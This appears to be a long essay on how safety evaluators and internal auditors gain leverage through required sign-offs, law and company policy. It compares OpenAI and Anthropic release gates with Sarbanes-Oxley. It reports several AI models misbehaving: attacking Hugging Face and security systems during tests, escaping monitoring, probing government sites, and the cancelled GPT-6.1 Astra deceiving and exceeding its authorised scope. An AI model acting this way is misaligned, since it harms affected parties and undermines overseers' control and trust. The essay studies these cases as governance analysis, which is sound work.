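After adjusting for company size and industry, Smith and colleagues found that the odds of adversarial testing were about 14 times higher where a company had a policy on generative AI. The difference in percentages is smaller than the difference in odds. If 3% of people at companies without a policy did such testing, odds 14 times higher would mean that about 31% of people at companies with one did, or roughly ten times as many. The policy may not have caused the testing, since a company that takes the risks seriously is likely to adopt both.

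Smith and colleagues counted delaying a product among the actions that need support from the wider organisation. That is plausible, but they did not include delay in the list of practices they gave respondents, so the survey cannot show which conditions make delay more likely. All the answers were self-reported. Google funded the research, and a large Californian technology company circulated the interview invitation to its employees and partners, although the researchers promised that the company would not see the data.

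### Law as the strongest argument

Staff have much more confidence in the law than in checklists. Ali and colleagues' interviewees agreed that regulation would make company leaders take ethics seriously, especially if it carried financial penalties. A social scientist who had worked at two large companies said that unclear law made it hard to argue that a company needed to take any particular step.

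Legal standards could also settle practical questions. When one interviewee recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked him what score they had to reach, and he often had no clear answer. AI companies partly solve this problem for dangerous capabilities by setting thresholds. Some interviewees worried that uniform rules could do harm, for example by forcing every platform to collect demographic information about its users.

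The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* reported using the law successfully. The researchers found that preparing for regulation was the most effective argument for getting product teams to act. One participant said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". This closely resembles Schelling's account of a negotiator whose hands are tied. However, it is a reviewer's view, since the researchers did not seek out the companies' legal and policy teams.

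Deng and colleagues found similar accounts across several other studies. Staff used existing and expected laws to justify spending on responsible AI, and the argument worked particularly well at companies that already had strong legal and compliance departments. Some companies hired staff and wrote internal policies before regulators had begun to enforce anything. Safety staff may therefore gain some influence before an expected law takes effect.

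Justifying work by legal requirements can make work that the law does not require harder to defend. One manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a fairness measure hurt the product and there was no legal risk in the near future, there was "virtually no way" to get the work done. Another participant had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the team moved to legal compliance. The participant felt that the team now served the company and its regulators instead of users. At an AI company, a law that names certain catastrophic risks could similarly help the evaluators who test for them while drawing staff and computing power away from dangers that legislators did not foresee.

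A legal duty also does not guarantee a competent review. Deng and colleagues describe a small group of studies in finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied. Companies in these fields often formally required fairness testing, but rarely gave staff systematic support or assigned people with the expertise to do it.

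## Approval gates at OpenAI and Anthropic

The responsible-AI staff in those studies found that the law was their best argument, but OpenAI and Anthropic set up their first approval gates, or required sign-offs, before any law required them. Court testimony, company documents and press reports show, for several of these gates, who could refuse approval, who could override a refusal, and whether the launch changed.

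### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI's earliest well-documented gate was the Deployment Safety Board, a panel it ran jointly with Microsoft, its main investor. The panel had to approve powerful new models before the public could use them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on users in India without the panel's approval. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, describes the episode in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. She writes that the independent directors learned of the test only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

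Microsoft already had the model and could start a test without the panel's approval, so nobody had to overrule the panel. A required approval stops a launch only if the people who control the servers refuse to proceed without it.

In December 2022 the directors were also considering three contested additions to GPT-4, and Altman assured them that the panel had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and, according to Hagey, found that the panel had approved only one. The approval requirement helped Toner because approvals leave a record she could check, whereas an assurance from Altman that the additions were safe would have given her nothing to check.

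The directors had no proportionate way to respond. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that the test in India was one of the red flags that led them to fire Altman in November 2023. Within days, almost all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave, and he returned. Dismissing a chief executive is too drastic a penalty for most skipped reviews, and directors now know it may fail.

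### Murati's testimony

The panel came up again in May 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in a federal court in Oakland. In a recorded deposition played to jurors, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said that Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the panel, Futurism's *Under Oath* reported. She answered "No" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, according to AI Directory's summary of a report by The Verge. The summary adds that she had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's, and that she made sure the panel reviewed the model anyway.

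Murati was not a neutral witness. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that she also said Altman was "creating chaos" and at times deceived her and others. The jury's verdict for OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026) does not settle what Altman told her, because Musk had sued over the company's conversion to a for-profit business. Her account is still fairly strong evidence, because she gave it under oath and Kwon was in a position to contradict it. Hagey had also described the same exchange a year earlier, identifying the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

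The requirement helped Murati by shifting the disagreement from whether a model was safe enough, a judgement on which Altman outranked her, to whether the lawyers had granted an exemption, a factual question that Kwon could answer.

Murati was also one of the company's most senior people, and her job was to build models rather than enforce safety rules. An evaluator several levels below her might not dare to ask the top lawyer whether the chief executive had told the truth. If every exemption had to be in writing and carry a lawyer's name, the evaluator could ask to see the document without accusing anyone. Murati did get a review, but her testimony does not establish that it changed the model or delayed its release.

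### One week to test GPT-4o

A company can also hold the required review but leave too little time for it. In December 2023 OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework, which required tests for catastrophic risks before launch. GPT-4o was an early trial of the new procedure. OpenAI announced the model on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference.

The Washington Post reported that July that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the launch date. One person said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release, and that "We basically failed at the process." A member of the preparedness team confirmed that the tests had taken a single week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but that the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI's spokesperson said it "didn't cut corners on our safety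 process" and acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

These accounts are compatible, because staff may have run every test on the list and still had no time to follow up an odd result. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a post-launch analysis found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's minds. OpenAI's published system card rated that risk as medium, a level at which the framework allowed release. More time might therefore have led to a different finding but the same decision to release the model.

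The framework gave evaluators the right to run a test but set no minimum period for it, so an evaluator who wanted another week would have had to ask for it as a favour. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss cuts her checks short when a decision is urgent. OpenAI's executives had the same incentive because a rival's event was a day away.

### Who advises and who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and leadership decides. OpenAI has kept the outline of this arrangement since the framework began. At that time, the chief executive appointed the group's members for one-year terms and the board was at the top of the hierarchy, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. The group cannot block a launch and can only make one harder to defend, because leaders who overrule it leave a record of doing so.

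At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee is the body that can refuse approval. OpenAI created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recounts that its members at first included Altman and several of the company's technical leaders, among them the head of security and the chief scientist. The committee could hardly act as a check on Altman, the chief executive, while he was a member. In September 2024 OpenAI made it independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and said that it could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI has since confirmed the committee's powers in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

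The committee comes closest to having a veto in OpenAI's approval chain, because its members do not report to anyone who sells the product. But they are outside directors who learn about a model mainly from briefings by the company's leaders, so the people who prepare those briefings may hold much of the real authority behind the committee's formal power. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted or delayed a release, he declined to say, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

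The committee also depends on the wider board. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reported that Altman's allies now filled the board that once had the power to fire him. That is a judgement about the directors' loyalties, and directors who like a chief executive may still delay his product. But safety staff cannot assume that the board will be sympathetic to the concerns that reach it.

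### Safety staff move under research

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety organisation back into research, and the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. The Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which tested for catastrophic risks, at the end of the month. An OpenAI spokesperson told the technology site TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and AI self-improvement risks all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety.

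OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree mainly about what to call the arrangement. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for each kind of risk, and OpenAI did not dispute that. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

The change could help or hurt safety staff. An evaluator who works beside the engineers learns about a fault earlier and can get it fixed without a formal objection. TNW notes that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them. But research leaders want their models to succeed, and a safety leader inside their organisation has to raise objections with the people who set its budget and priorities. Spreading the work also makes it less clear who should say that a model has crossed a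 threshold.

### Astra and the "Critical" rating

The new arrangement was tested almost immediately. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of evaluations. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

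Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. The rule was worded so that work stayed paused as long as evaluators could not rule out that Astra was dangerous, which put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to continue.

A separate pause in training began in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". This pause is weaker evidence for the power of a required step, because a public disaster had already given executives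 a strong reason to stop.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and said that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The gate therefore delayed the launch for less than four weeks after the first announcement, though OpenAI has not said publicly when it would otherwise have released the model.

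OpenAI changed Astra before releasing it. It trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, added monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions, and at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It also accepted that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, a commercial cost. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

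TNW pointed out that OpenAI had not named the people who made the August decision. Safety staff may have forced the delay on reluctant executives, or the executives may have wanted it just as much, since a second incident after the Hugging Face attack would have been very damaging. The framework's main effects were probably to set when the company had to choose and to make it awkward to carry on as before.

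The August changes also gave some power to staff well below the executives. OpenAI set up monitoring of its models during training and testing, and the most serious alerts now page the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, without first having to persuade an executive that the danger is real. The rule covers work inside the company and is not required for launches.

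### Stopping a model without saying what would restart it

OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not published that standard, so it set the standard for its own model while the model was on hold, and then decided that the model had met it.

The published results show that the safeguards improved. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, the older model tried this in 56% of runs and Astra never did. But outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards were good enough, because nobody published a pass mark. If OpenAI had announced in July that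 it required a 95% refusal rate, Astra would have failed, and if it had announced 90%, Astra would have passed.

OpenAI could have published a provisional standard and explained each change, though it has a reasonable defence for having no standard. Before August nobody had tested a model with these abilities, and a number chosen in 2023 might have measured the wrong thing. Engineers might also have trained the model to reach the number without making it much safer. These are good reasons to revise a standard when new evidence comes in, but weaker reasons to have none.

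Because the condition for starting again is less clear than the threshold for stopping, the product team can keep asking during a delay whether the safeguards are good enough now. Safety staff can win the argument for stopping and still have to defend it repeatedly.

The same problem recurred when OpenAI paused training in September over its agents' activity on government websites, its second pause in three months. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), and only OpenAI can know when it has met that condition.

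### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days after that pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back for instructions. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported what it had done.

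The comparison with a predecessor gives staff a useful argument. Even people who disagree about how much deception is acceptable in an AI model would find it hard to defend selling a new version that deceives people more than the one already on sale. A rule that no release may do worse than the last on certain tests would be easy to state and fairly easy to check, although it would do nothing about a fault that both versions shared.

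Cancelling this launch also cost OpenAI little by industry standards. As Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in the month and two smaller models the week before, and customers could keep using those. In terms of the executive's calculation, D was only the extra revenue from an improvement, while the recent incidents had made H look very large. The researchers' objection might have had less effect if OpenAI had needed the model to catch up with a rival.

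Jain explained the decision publicly, but this does not show that she had the right to make it. Under OpenAI's approval process, leadership could have rejected her advice, and then only the board's committee could have stopped the launch.

### A veto for each senior reviewer

On the same day, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases in training, which for the first time described individual vetoes. OpenAI called these "initial guidelines" and said it was working on a framework to codify them. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu (卜) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarises the decision process. Once a team has written its safety case for a training run, another person must look for holes in the argument and write a dissent that includes an independent view of the risk. The training team must answer the dissent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head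 or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the run.

The written dissent may be the more useful of the two for ordinary staff. People who raise objections are usually seen as difficult, but here objecting is the person's assignment, and an empty dissent would look like poor work. Much depends on who picks the writer, because a team that can choose a friendly colleague will get a mild dissent.

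The vetoes are unusual because a single reviewer can refuse approval. The research leaders therefore have to persuade the head of safety, whom they could outvote if the reviewers decided by majority. However, two of the three named posts belong to people whose main job is to advance research, so their vetoes add protection only when they are worried themselves. The summary also omits whether the chief executive can overrule a refusal, which would make these sign-offs rather than vetoes in the strict sense.

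OpenAI also wants performance reviews to cover safety, with the senior leaders in charge of a run directly accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident. This addresses the problem described by a product manager who told Smith and colleagues that promotions depended on shipping. A leader whose bonus suffers when a safety case turns out to be wrong has a reason to want a good one, but may also have a reason to define an incident narrowly.

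The whole process applies to training runs, so unlike a launch review, it can cover models that the company never releases. OpenAI was still introducing the process when it published the guidelines.

### Objections to leaving the decision with the company

The three employees whom OpenAI dismissed a few days after publishing the guidelines have since confirmed that they all worked on safety and alignment, and that one of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent an October letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. In it, they denied acting outside the company's norms and said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives one side of a dispute, and OpenAI said it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information.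 Still, a right to dissent in writing is less useful to an employee who has just seen the programme's co-leader lose her job, whatever the reason.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI raises a different doubt. He says he led the writing of the required safety reports for the company's major launches, 12 of them according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an October essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and he blamed the company's culture. OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Robinson wrote that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continued to improve its safety measures.

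Robinson wants the rigour of a nuclear plant, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports. His experience suggests that requiring staff to write a report for each launch does little to slow launches if nobody has to approve the report. This is one person's view, formed before the September guidelines could have had any effect.

Others conclude that the company should not make the final decision. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, used the dismissals to argue against self-policing. Koch helps whistleblowers at AI companies, so he sees many of the cases where internal channels have failed and few where they have worked. But his conclusion does not depend on executives acting in bad faith, because even conscientious ones have to judge their own model against their own standard while their competitors are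 releasing products.

The case for leaving the decision inside the company is that nobody else could make it as quickly. OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra the day after forming them, and it knew far more about the model than any outsider. There was also no obvious outsider to take over the decision. After the September pause, President Trump said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". OpenAI promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test Astra, but the company still makes the decision if outside assessors can only advise.

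### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a firmer commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level had its own safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training or hold back a model if it reached a level before the safeguards were ready. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found such conditions in every company policy it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

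At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both had to approve the decision. From October 2024 that officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. A founder can refuse a chief executive far more easily than an employee can, but also has more to lose from a missed launch.

The policy changed how Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model under the third safety level, with tighter security and with classifiers, programs that check conversations and block dangerous answers. As with Astra, uncertainty was enough to trigger the safeguards, and the model went on sale once they were in place.

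When Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, it said the old version was meant to make employees treat safeguards as launch requirements and build them sooner. Anthropic said this had worked for the third level, where the need to comply had pushed teams to develop better classifiers. This is a company's favourable account of its own policy, and we don't know how good the classifiers would have been without it. But the mechanism is believable, because a team building a safeguard will get engineers sooner if the next model cannot ship without it.

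Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic amended its security standard for the third level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. This was an early sign that the company might loosen its policy under strain. The amendment may have been sensible, since it is very hard to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model. But an employee who had planned to object that the company did not meet the old standard would have lost her grounds for objecting.

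The February 2026 revision went much further and dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Besides the argument about careless rivals setting the pace, Anthropic gave three practical reasons. It was unsure, given the state of evaluation science, whether models had crossed some thresholds, governments had done less than it had hoped, and one company might be unable to meet the requirements of the higher levels alone. It said it could have defined those levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Kaplan told Time magazine that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". According to Time, the new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders think both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

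Under the old policy, an evaluator who showed that a model had crossed a threshold could point to what had to happen next. Safety staff lost that leverage in this revision. An evaluator's finding now goes into a Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer weigh it against other considerations, including their view of the competition, which evaluators are badly placed to dispute.

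She may also have gained something. If a finding would stop the company for months, everyone has a reason to dispute it, and evaluators are pressured to conclude that the threshold hasn't quite been met. A finding with milder consequences is easier to report honestly. A promise that executives would never have kept also gave staff less power than it seemed to. I think the loss matters more, because the third safety level had shown that a firm requirement could get the company to commit engineers and money, at least while the burden of complying was still tolerable.

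### Rules that a company can rewrite

Both companies revised their policies at about the time the policies began to constrain them. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, 11 days after the framework's highest threshold had first slowed a model. It wanted to extend its safeguards across training because the Hugging Face attack had exposed a gap there. Constantin reported that the monitoring had not covered the model that escaped because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI's revision appears to tighten its policy, while Anthropic's appeared to loosen its own. An employee could not have prevented either change by citing the old text.

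The executives could release themselves from rules they had written, as Schelling's account of commitment would predict. When a policy becomes expensive, the argument shifts from whether the model meets the rule to whether the company should keep it, and evaluators have no special knowledge about the latter. Unlike a law, a company's policy also does not bind its rivals.

One advantage of private rules is that companies can write and change them quickly. OpenAI wrote new security requirements within weeks of the Hugging Face attack and could drop any that did not work. A legislature would have taken far longer and might have locked the wrong details into law.

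Persuasion shows the difference between the two kinds of rule. In April 2025 OpenAI removed this risk, which had given GPT-4o its medium rating, from the Preparedness Framework, and critics quoted by Fortune (2025) objected. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe thought that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue, or deal with it through its rules on how people may use its models. After the removal, an evaluator who wanted to test for persuasion before a launch could cite no requirement in the company's own policy. But the European Union's code of practice for AI developers lists harmful manipulation among the risks they must assess, so OpenAI covers the subject in the separate framework it wrote to comply with the law. OpenAI cannot remove it from that framework on its own, but it can decide how much work to put into it, and so far it has called its approach exploratory.

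## Sarbanes-Oxley and the standing of internal control staff

OpenAI and Anthropic could rewrite their own approval rules when the rules became burdensome, but executives of companies listed on American stock exchanges cannot rewrite the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. The U.S. Congress passed it that July, after false accounts had brought down Enron, an energy company, and WorldCom, a telephone company.

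The Act covers financial accounts rather than product safety, but the staff who check those accounts are in much the same position as evaluators at an AI company. Executives announce a date for the quarterly results, investors expect a certain profit, and an accountant who thinks the figure is wrong has to tell the people who want to publish it. There is also far more research on the Act than on any AI company's safety rules. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviews more than 120 papers about it.

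### What the law requires

Internal controls are the routines that keep errors and theft out of a company's accounts, such as having one employee approve a payment and another make it. Internal auditors are employees who test whether these routines work and report to managers and the board. The outside auditor is an independent accounting firm that gives an opinion on the accounts every year.

Section 302 makes the chief executive and the chief financial officer personally certify every quarterly and annual report. Each states that she has reviewed the report, that as far as she knows it contains no materially untrue statement, and that it fairly presents the company's finances. Both also accept responsibility for the internal controls. They must tell the outside auditor and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in the controls and about any fraud, however small, that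 involves managers or other employees with a significant role in the controls.

Section 906 adds a second certificate with criminal penalties. An officer who signs it knowing that the report does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If she does so wilfully, the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years. Under section 304, both officers have to repay a year's bonuses if misconduct forces the company to restate, or correct, its published accounts.

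Section 404 requires management to assess in each annual report whether the company's internal controls were effective at the end of the financial year. The outside auditor must also give an opinion. The most serious adverse finding is a material weakness, a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will go unnoticed. Companies worth less than $75 million do not need the auditor's opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, postponed the requirement for them several times, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010.

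Section 301 covers the audit committee, a group of directors who may not take fees from the company beyond their pay as directors. The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor and settles the auditor's disagreements with management. It must give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about the accounts, and it can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense.

Section 806 forbids a listed company from dismissing, demoting, threatening or harassing an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes to be fraud against shareholders. It covers reports to a federal agency, Congress or her own supervisor. Under the original text, she had 90 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to federal court if she had no decision after 180 days. If she wins, she gets her job back, with lost pay and legal costs.

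None of these provisions gives internal auditors a veto. Section 303 makes it illegal for executives to fraudulently coerce or mislead the outside auditor, but it does not cover pressure on internal auditors.

### What a personal signature changes

An officer who signs a report breaks section 906 only if she knows that something is wrong with it. An internal auditor who has found a serious error can therefore gain leverage by describing it in a memo to the officer, who may commit a crime if she signs the report after reading the memo. The auditor has this leverage even without a right to refuse sign-off. The threat is also more personal than a corporate fine, because the officer herself could go to prison.

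But the same rule gives executives a reason to avoid hearing bad news. Section 302 makes avoiding it harder, because they must certify that they designed the controls so that others in the company bring them material information.

Many companies responded to the Act by asking division heads, and the accountants under them, to sign for their own figures before the chief executive and chief financial officer certify the company's reports. The Act does not require this practice, which is called sub-certification. It gives an accountant in a subsidiary a regular chance to object, because she must be asked for her signature every quarter and can withhold it or attach a reservation. It can also shift blame down the hierarchy, since a chief executive with 40 clean signatures from below can later say she had no reason to doubt the accounts. Researchers have paid much more attention to the top two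 executives' signatures, so it is hard to say which effect is more common.

Coates and Srinivasan found no sign that section 302 had made officers significantly more likely to face liability. Becker reported that people with judicial experience believe the probability of punishment deters people more than its severity. If they are right, the 20-year maximum sentence may have had less effect than its length suggests. Coates and Srinivasan also cite conflicting research on how investors reacted to the certificates. Griffin and Lont concluded that the certificates gave investors useful information, while Bhattacharya and colleagues found no reaction.

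### Publish the weakness or repair it

The requirement to have good controls comes from a 1977 law, not from section 404. Under section 404, a company may keep a weakness indefinitely if it tells investors.

Investors then press the company to repair the weakness. Hammersley and colleagues, whose work Coates and Srinivasan review, found that share prices fell 0.95% when companies disclosed a material weakness. A company worth $2 billion would lose $19 million in market value, so its executives have a reason to approve any repair that costs less. Companies that repaired a weakness could also raise money from shareholders more cheaply.

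The timing helps staff too. Management assesses the controls as they stand at the end of the financial year, so the company can still report effective controls if it fixes a weakness by then. Without section 404, managers could ignore an internal auditor's finding. Because of it, an auditor who finds a weakness in June can ask them to choose between paying to fix it by December and disclosing it the following spring.

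Some companies choose to disclose a material weakness. Johnstone and colleagues identified 733 American companies that did so in the three years to 2006. Within a year, 59% had fixed it, but after three years 30% were still disclosing the same weakness.

### Bigger budgets and longer meetings

*Changes in Internal Auditing During the Time of the Major US Accounting Scandals* (Carcello, Hermanson and Raghunandan, 2005) used data from 271 mid-sized American companies and found that internal audit budgets and staff increased markedly in these years. Internal auditors also met the audit committee more often and for longer. There was some evidence that budgets grew most at smaller companies, and at companies with strong cash flow or a higher risk of running short of cash. The budget figures do not show whether individual auditors earned more.

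Regular meetings with directors may have helped auditors more than the money did. An auditor who sees the directors regularly can mention a problem in passing instead of requesting a special meeting, which is almost an accusation in itself. Linck, Netter and Yang's *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, a study of 8,000 public companies, found that board committees met more often after the Act.

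Cohen, Hayes and colleagues interviewed 22 experienced directors for *The effectiveness of SOX regulation*. The directors thought the Act had helped audit committees monitor companies. Coates and Srinivasan add that these directors saw internal auditors gain status and responsibilities. In February 2005, a survey published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's association, went to 583 heads of internal audit at large companies. Only 78 replied, and they expected section 404 to change how companies regarded internal controls.

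Some of the new work was useful. In *Sarbanes Oxley Section 404 Work*, a survey of 171 internal auditors, respondents reported improvements in basics such as reconciling accounts and separating duties. Many companies also found vulnerabilities in their computer systems.

But section 404 used up much of the new capacity. In the first years, many internal audit departments spent half or more of their time on it, and many audit heads thought this took staff away from riskier parts of the business. By early 2007, the first companies were reaching their third year of compliance. The consulting firm Protiviti found that only a quarter of companies had moved their auditors back towards ordinary work by then, up from one in ten in 2005, according to *US internal audit focus moving off Sox, says survey*.

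An internal audit department can therefore grow while its head loses much of her freedom to choose what to examine. Evaluators at AI companies would face the same risk under a law that required many tests.

### The law or the scandals

The accounting scandals may have contributed more to internal auditors' gains than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did. Carcello and colleagues measured changes around the time of the Enron and WorldCom collapses, but companies did not have to comply with section 404 until November 2004. Frightened boards might have hired more auditors without any law. They may also have been preparing for the new requirements, as some technology companies did when they hired responsible-AI staff before regulators began enforcing any rules. Carcello and colleagues had no comparison group of companies that went through the scandals but were not subject to the Act.

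The $75 million exemption provides a comparison group for other outcomes. Companies just above and just below the threshold faced the same nervous investors after Enron, but only those above it had to comply with section 404 at first. Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, compared the two groups and found that section 404 led companies to report more conservative profits. It also raised audit fees by 86%, according to Coates and Srinivasan, or about $528,000 for an average company worth about $135 million. Iliev concluded that, on balance, compliance reduced the market value of small companies.

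Coates and Srinivasan also describe evidence from a rule that made American banks start reporting on their internal controls in 1992, a decade before Enron. Altamuro and Beatty found that the sums banks set aside for bad loans then matched their later losses more closely. Arping and Sautner found that analysts forecast the profits of European companies with American listings more accurately once section 404 applied to them. The improvement was larger than for similar companies without American listings.

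These comparisons make it fairly likely that section 404 itself improved accounts. But they did not measure the standing of internal auditors, so the evidence that the law raised that standing comes mainly from what directors and auditors said.

### Pressure to drop a finding

Higher status did not stop executives from interfering. For a 2015 study of political pressure on internal auditors, published by the institute's research foundation, Larry Rittenberg and Patricia Miller surveyed about 500 heads of internal audit in North America. Nearly 55% said that someone had directed them at least once to omit or modify an important finding, according to the Wisconsin School of Business's *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings*.

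FM magazine's *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit’s objectivity* (2015) also reported that 49% said someone had told them not to do audit work in high-risk areas. Such an instruction may do more damage than an order to change a finding, because it leaves the auditor with no finding to defend.

These figures do not show how many audit heads gave in. The survey asked about anything that had ever happened, so some of the incidents may predate the Act. But more than a decade after Congress passed it, a typical head of internal audit had experienced this kind of pressure.

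Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure* examined the problem using a survey of more than 14,500 audit professionals in 166 countries. CFO magazine reported that 23% said they had been ordered to suppress or significantly change a finding they believed to be valid. Another 11% preferred not to answer. Executives who want a finding changed usually approach the head of the department rather than a junior auditor, which may explain part of the difference from the North American figure.

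Finance chiefs outrank internal auditors, but they also give in to pressure from chief executives. In *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?*, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2010) studied cases that came to light between 1982 and 2005. The finance chiefs' pay depended no more on the share price than that of finance chiefs at similar companies, which suggests that they did not falsify accounts to enrich themselves. The chief executives, however, had stronger financial incentives and more power than their counterparts elsewhere.

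The companies that manipulated their accounts had also changed finance chiefs more often in the three years beforehand. Feng and colleagues took this as a sign that finance chiefs who said no to the chief executive could lose their jobs.

Most of these cases predate the Act, so they are better evidence of the problem Congress faced than of whether the Act solved it. A finance chief now has a stronger reason to refuse, because she could go to prison. But section 301 gave the audit committee control over the appointment and pay of the outside auditor, not of the finance chief or the internal auditors. Feng and colleagues suggested involving the board or the audit committee in hiring and evaluating finance chiefs.

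### Weaknesses that companies did not report

*How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) examined the required assessments of companies that later restated their accounts and whose controls had been weak when they made the original errors. Only 32.4% of these companies had disclosed a material weakness in the reports that accompanied the faulty accounts. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective, and the proportion that disclosed a weakness had declined over time.

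Companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they were large, needed outside capital or paid their auditor high fees for non-audit services. They were more likely to report one if they were in poor financial health or had new managers or a new auditor. Incentives could explain much of this. A company about to sell shares has a lot to lose by admitting a weakness, while a new finance chief can blame it on her predecessor.

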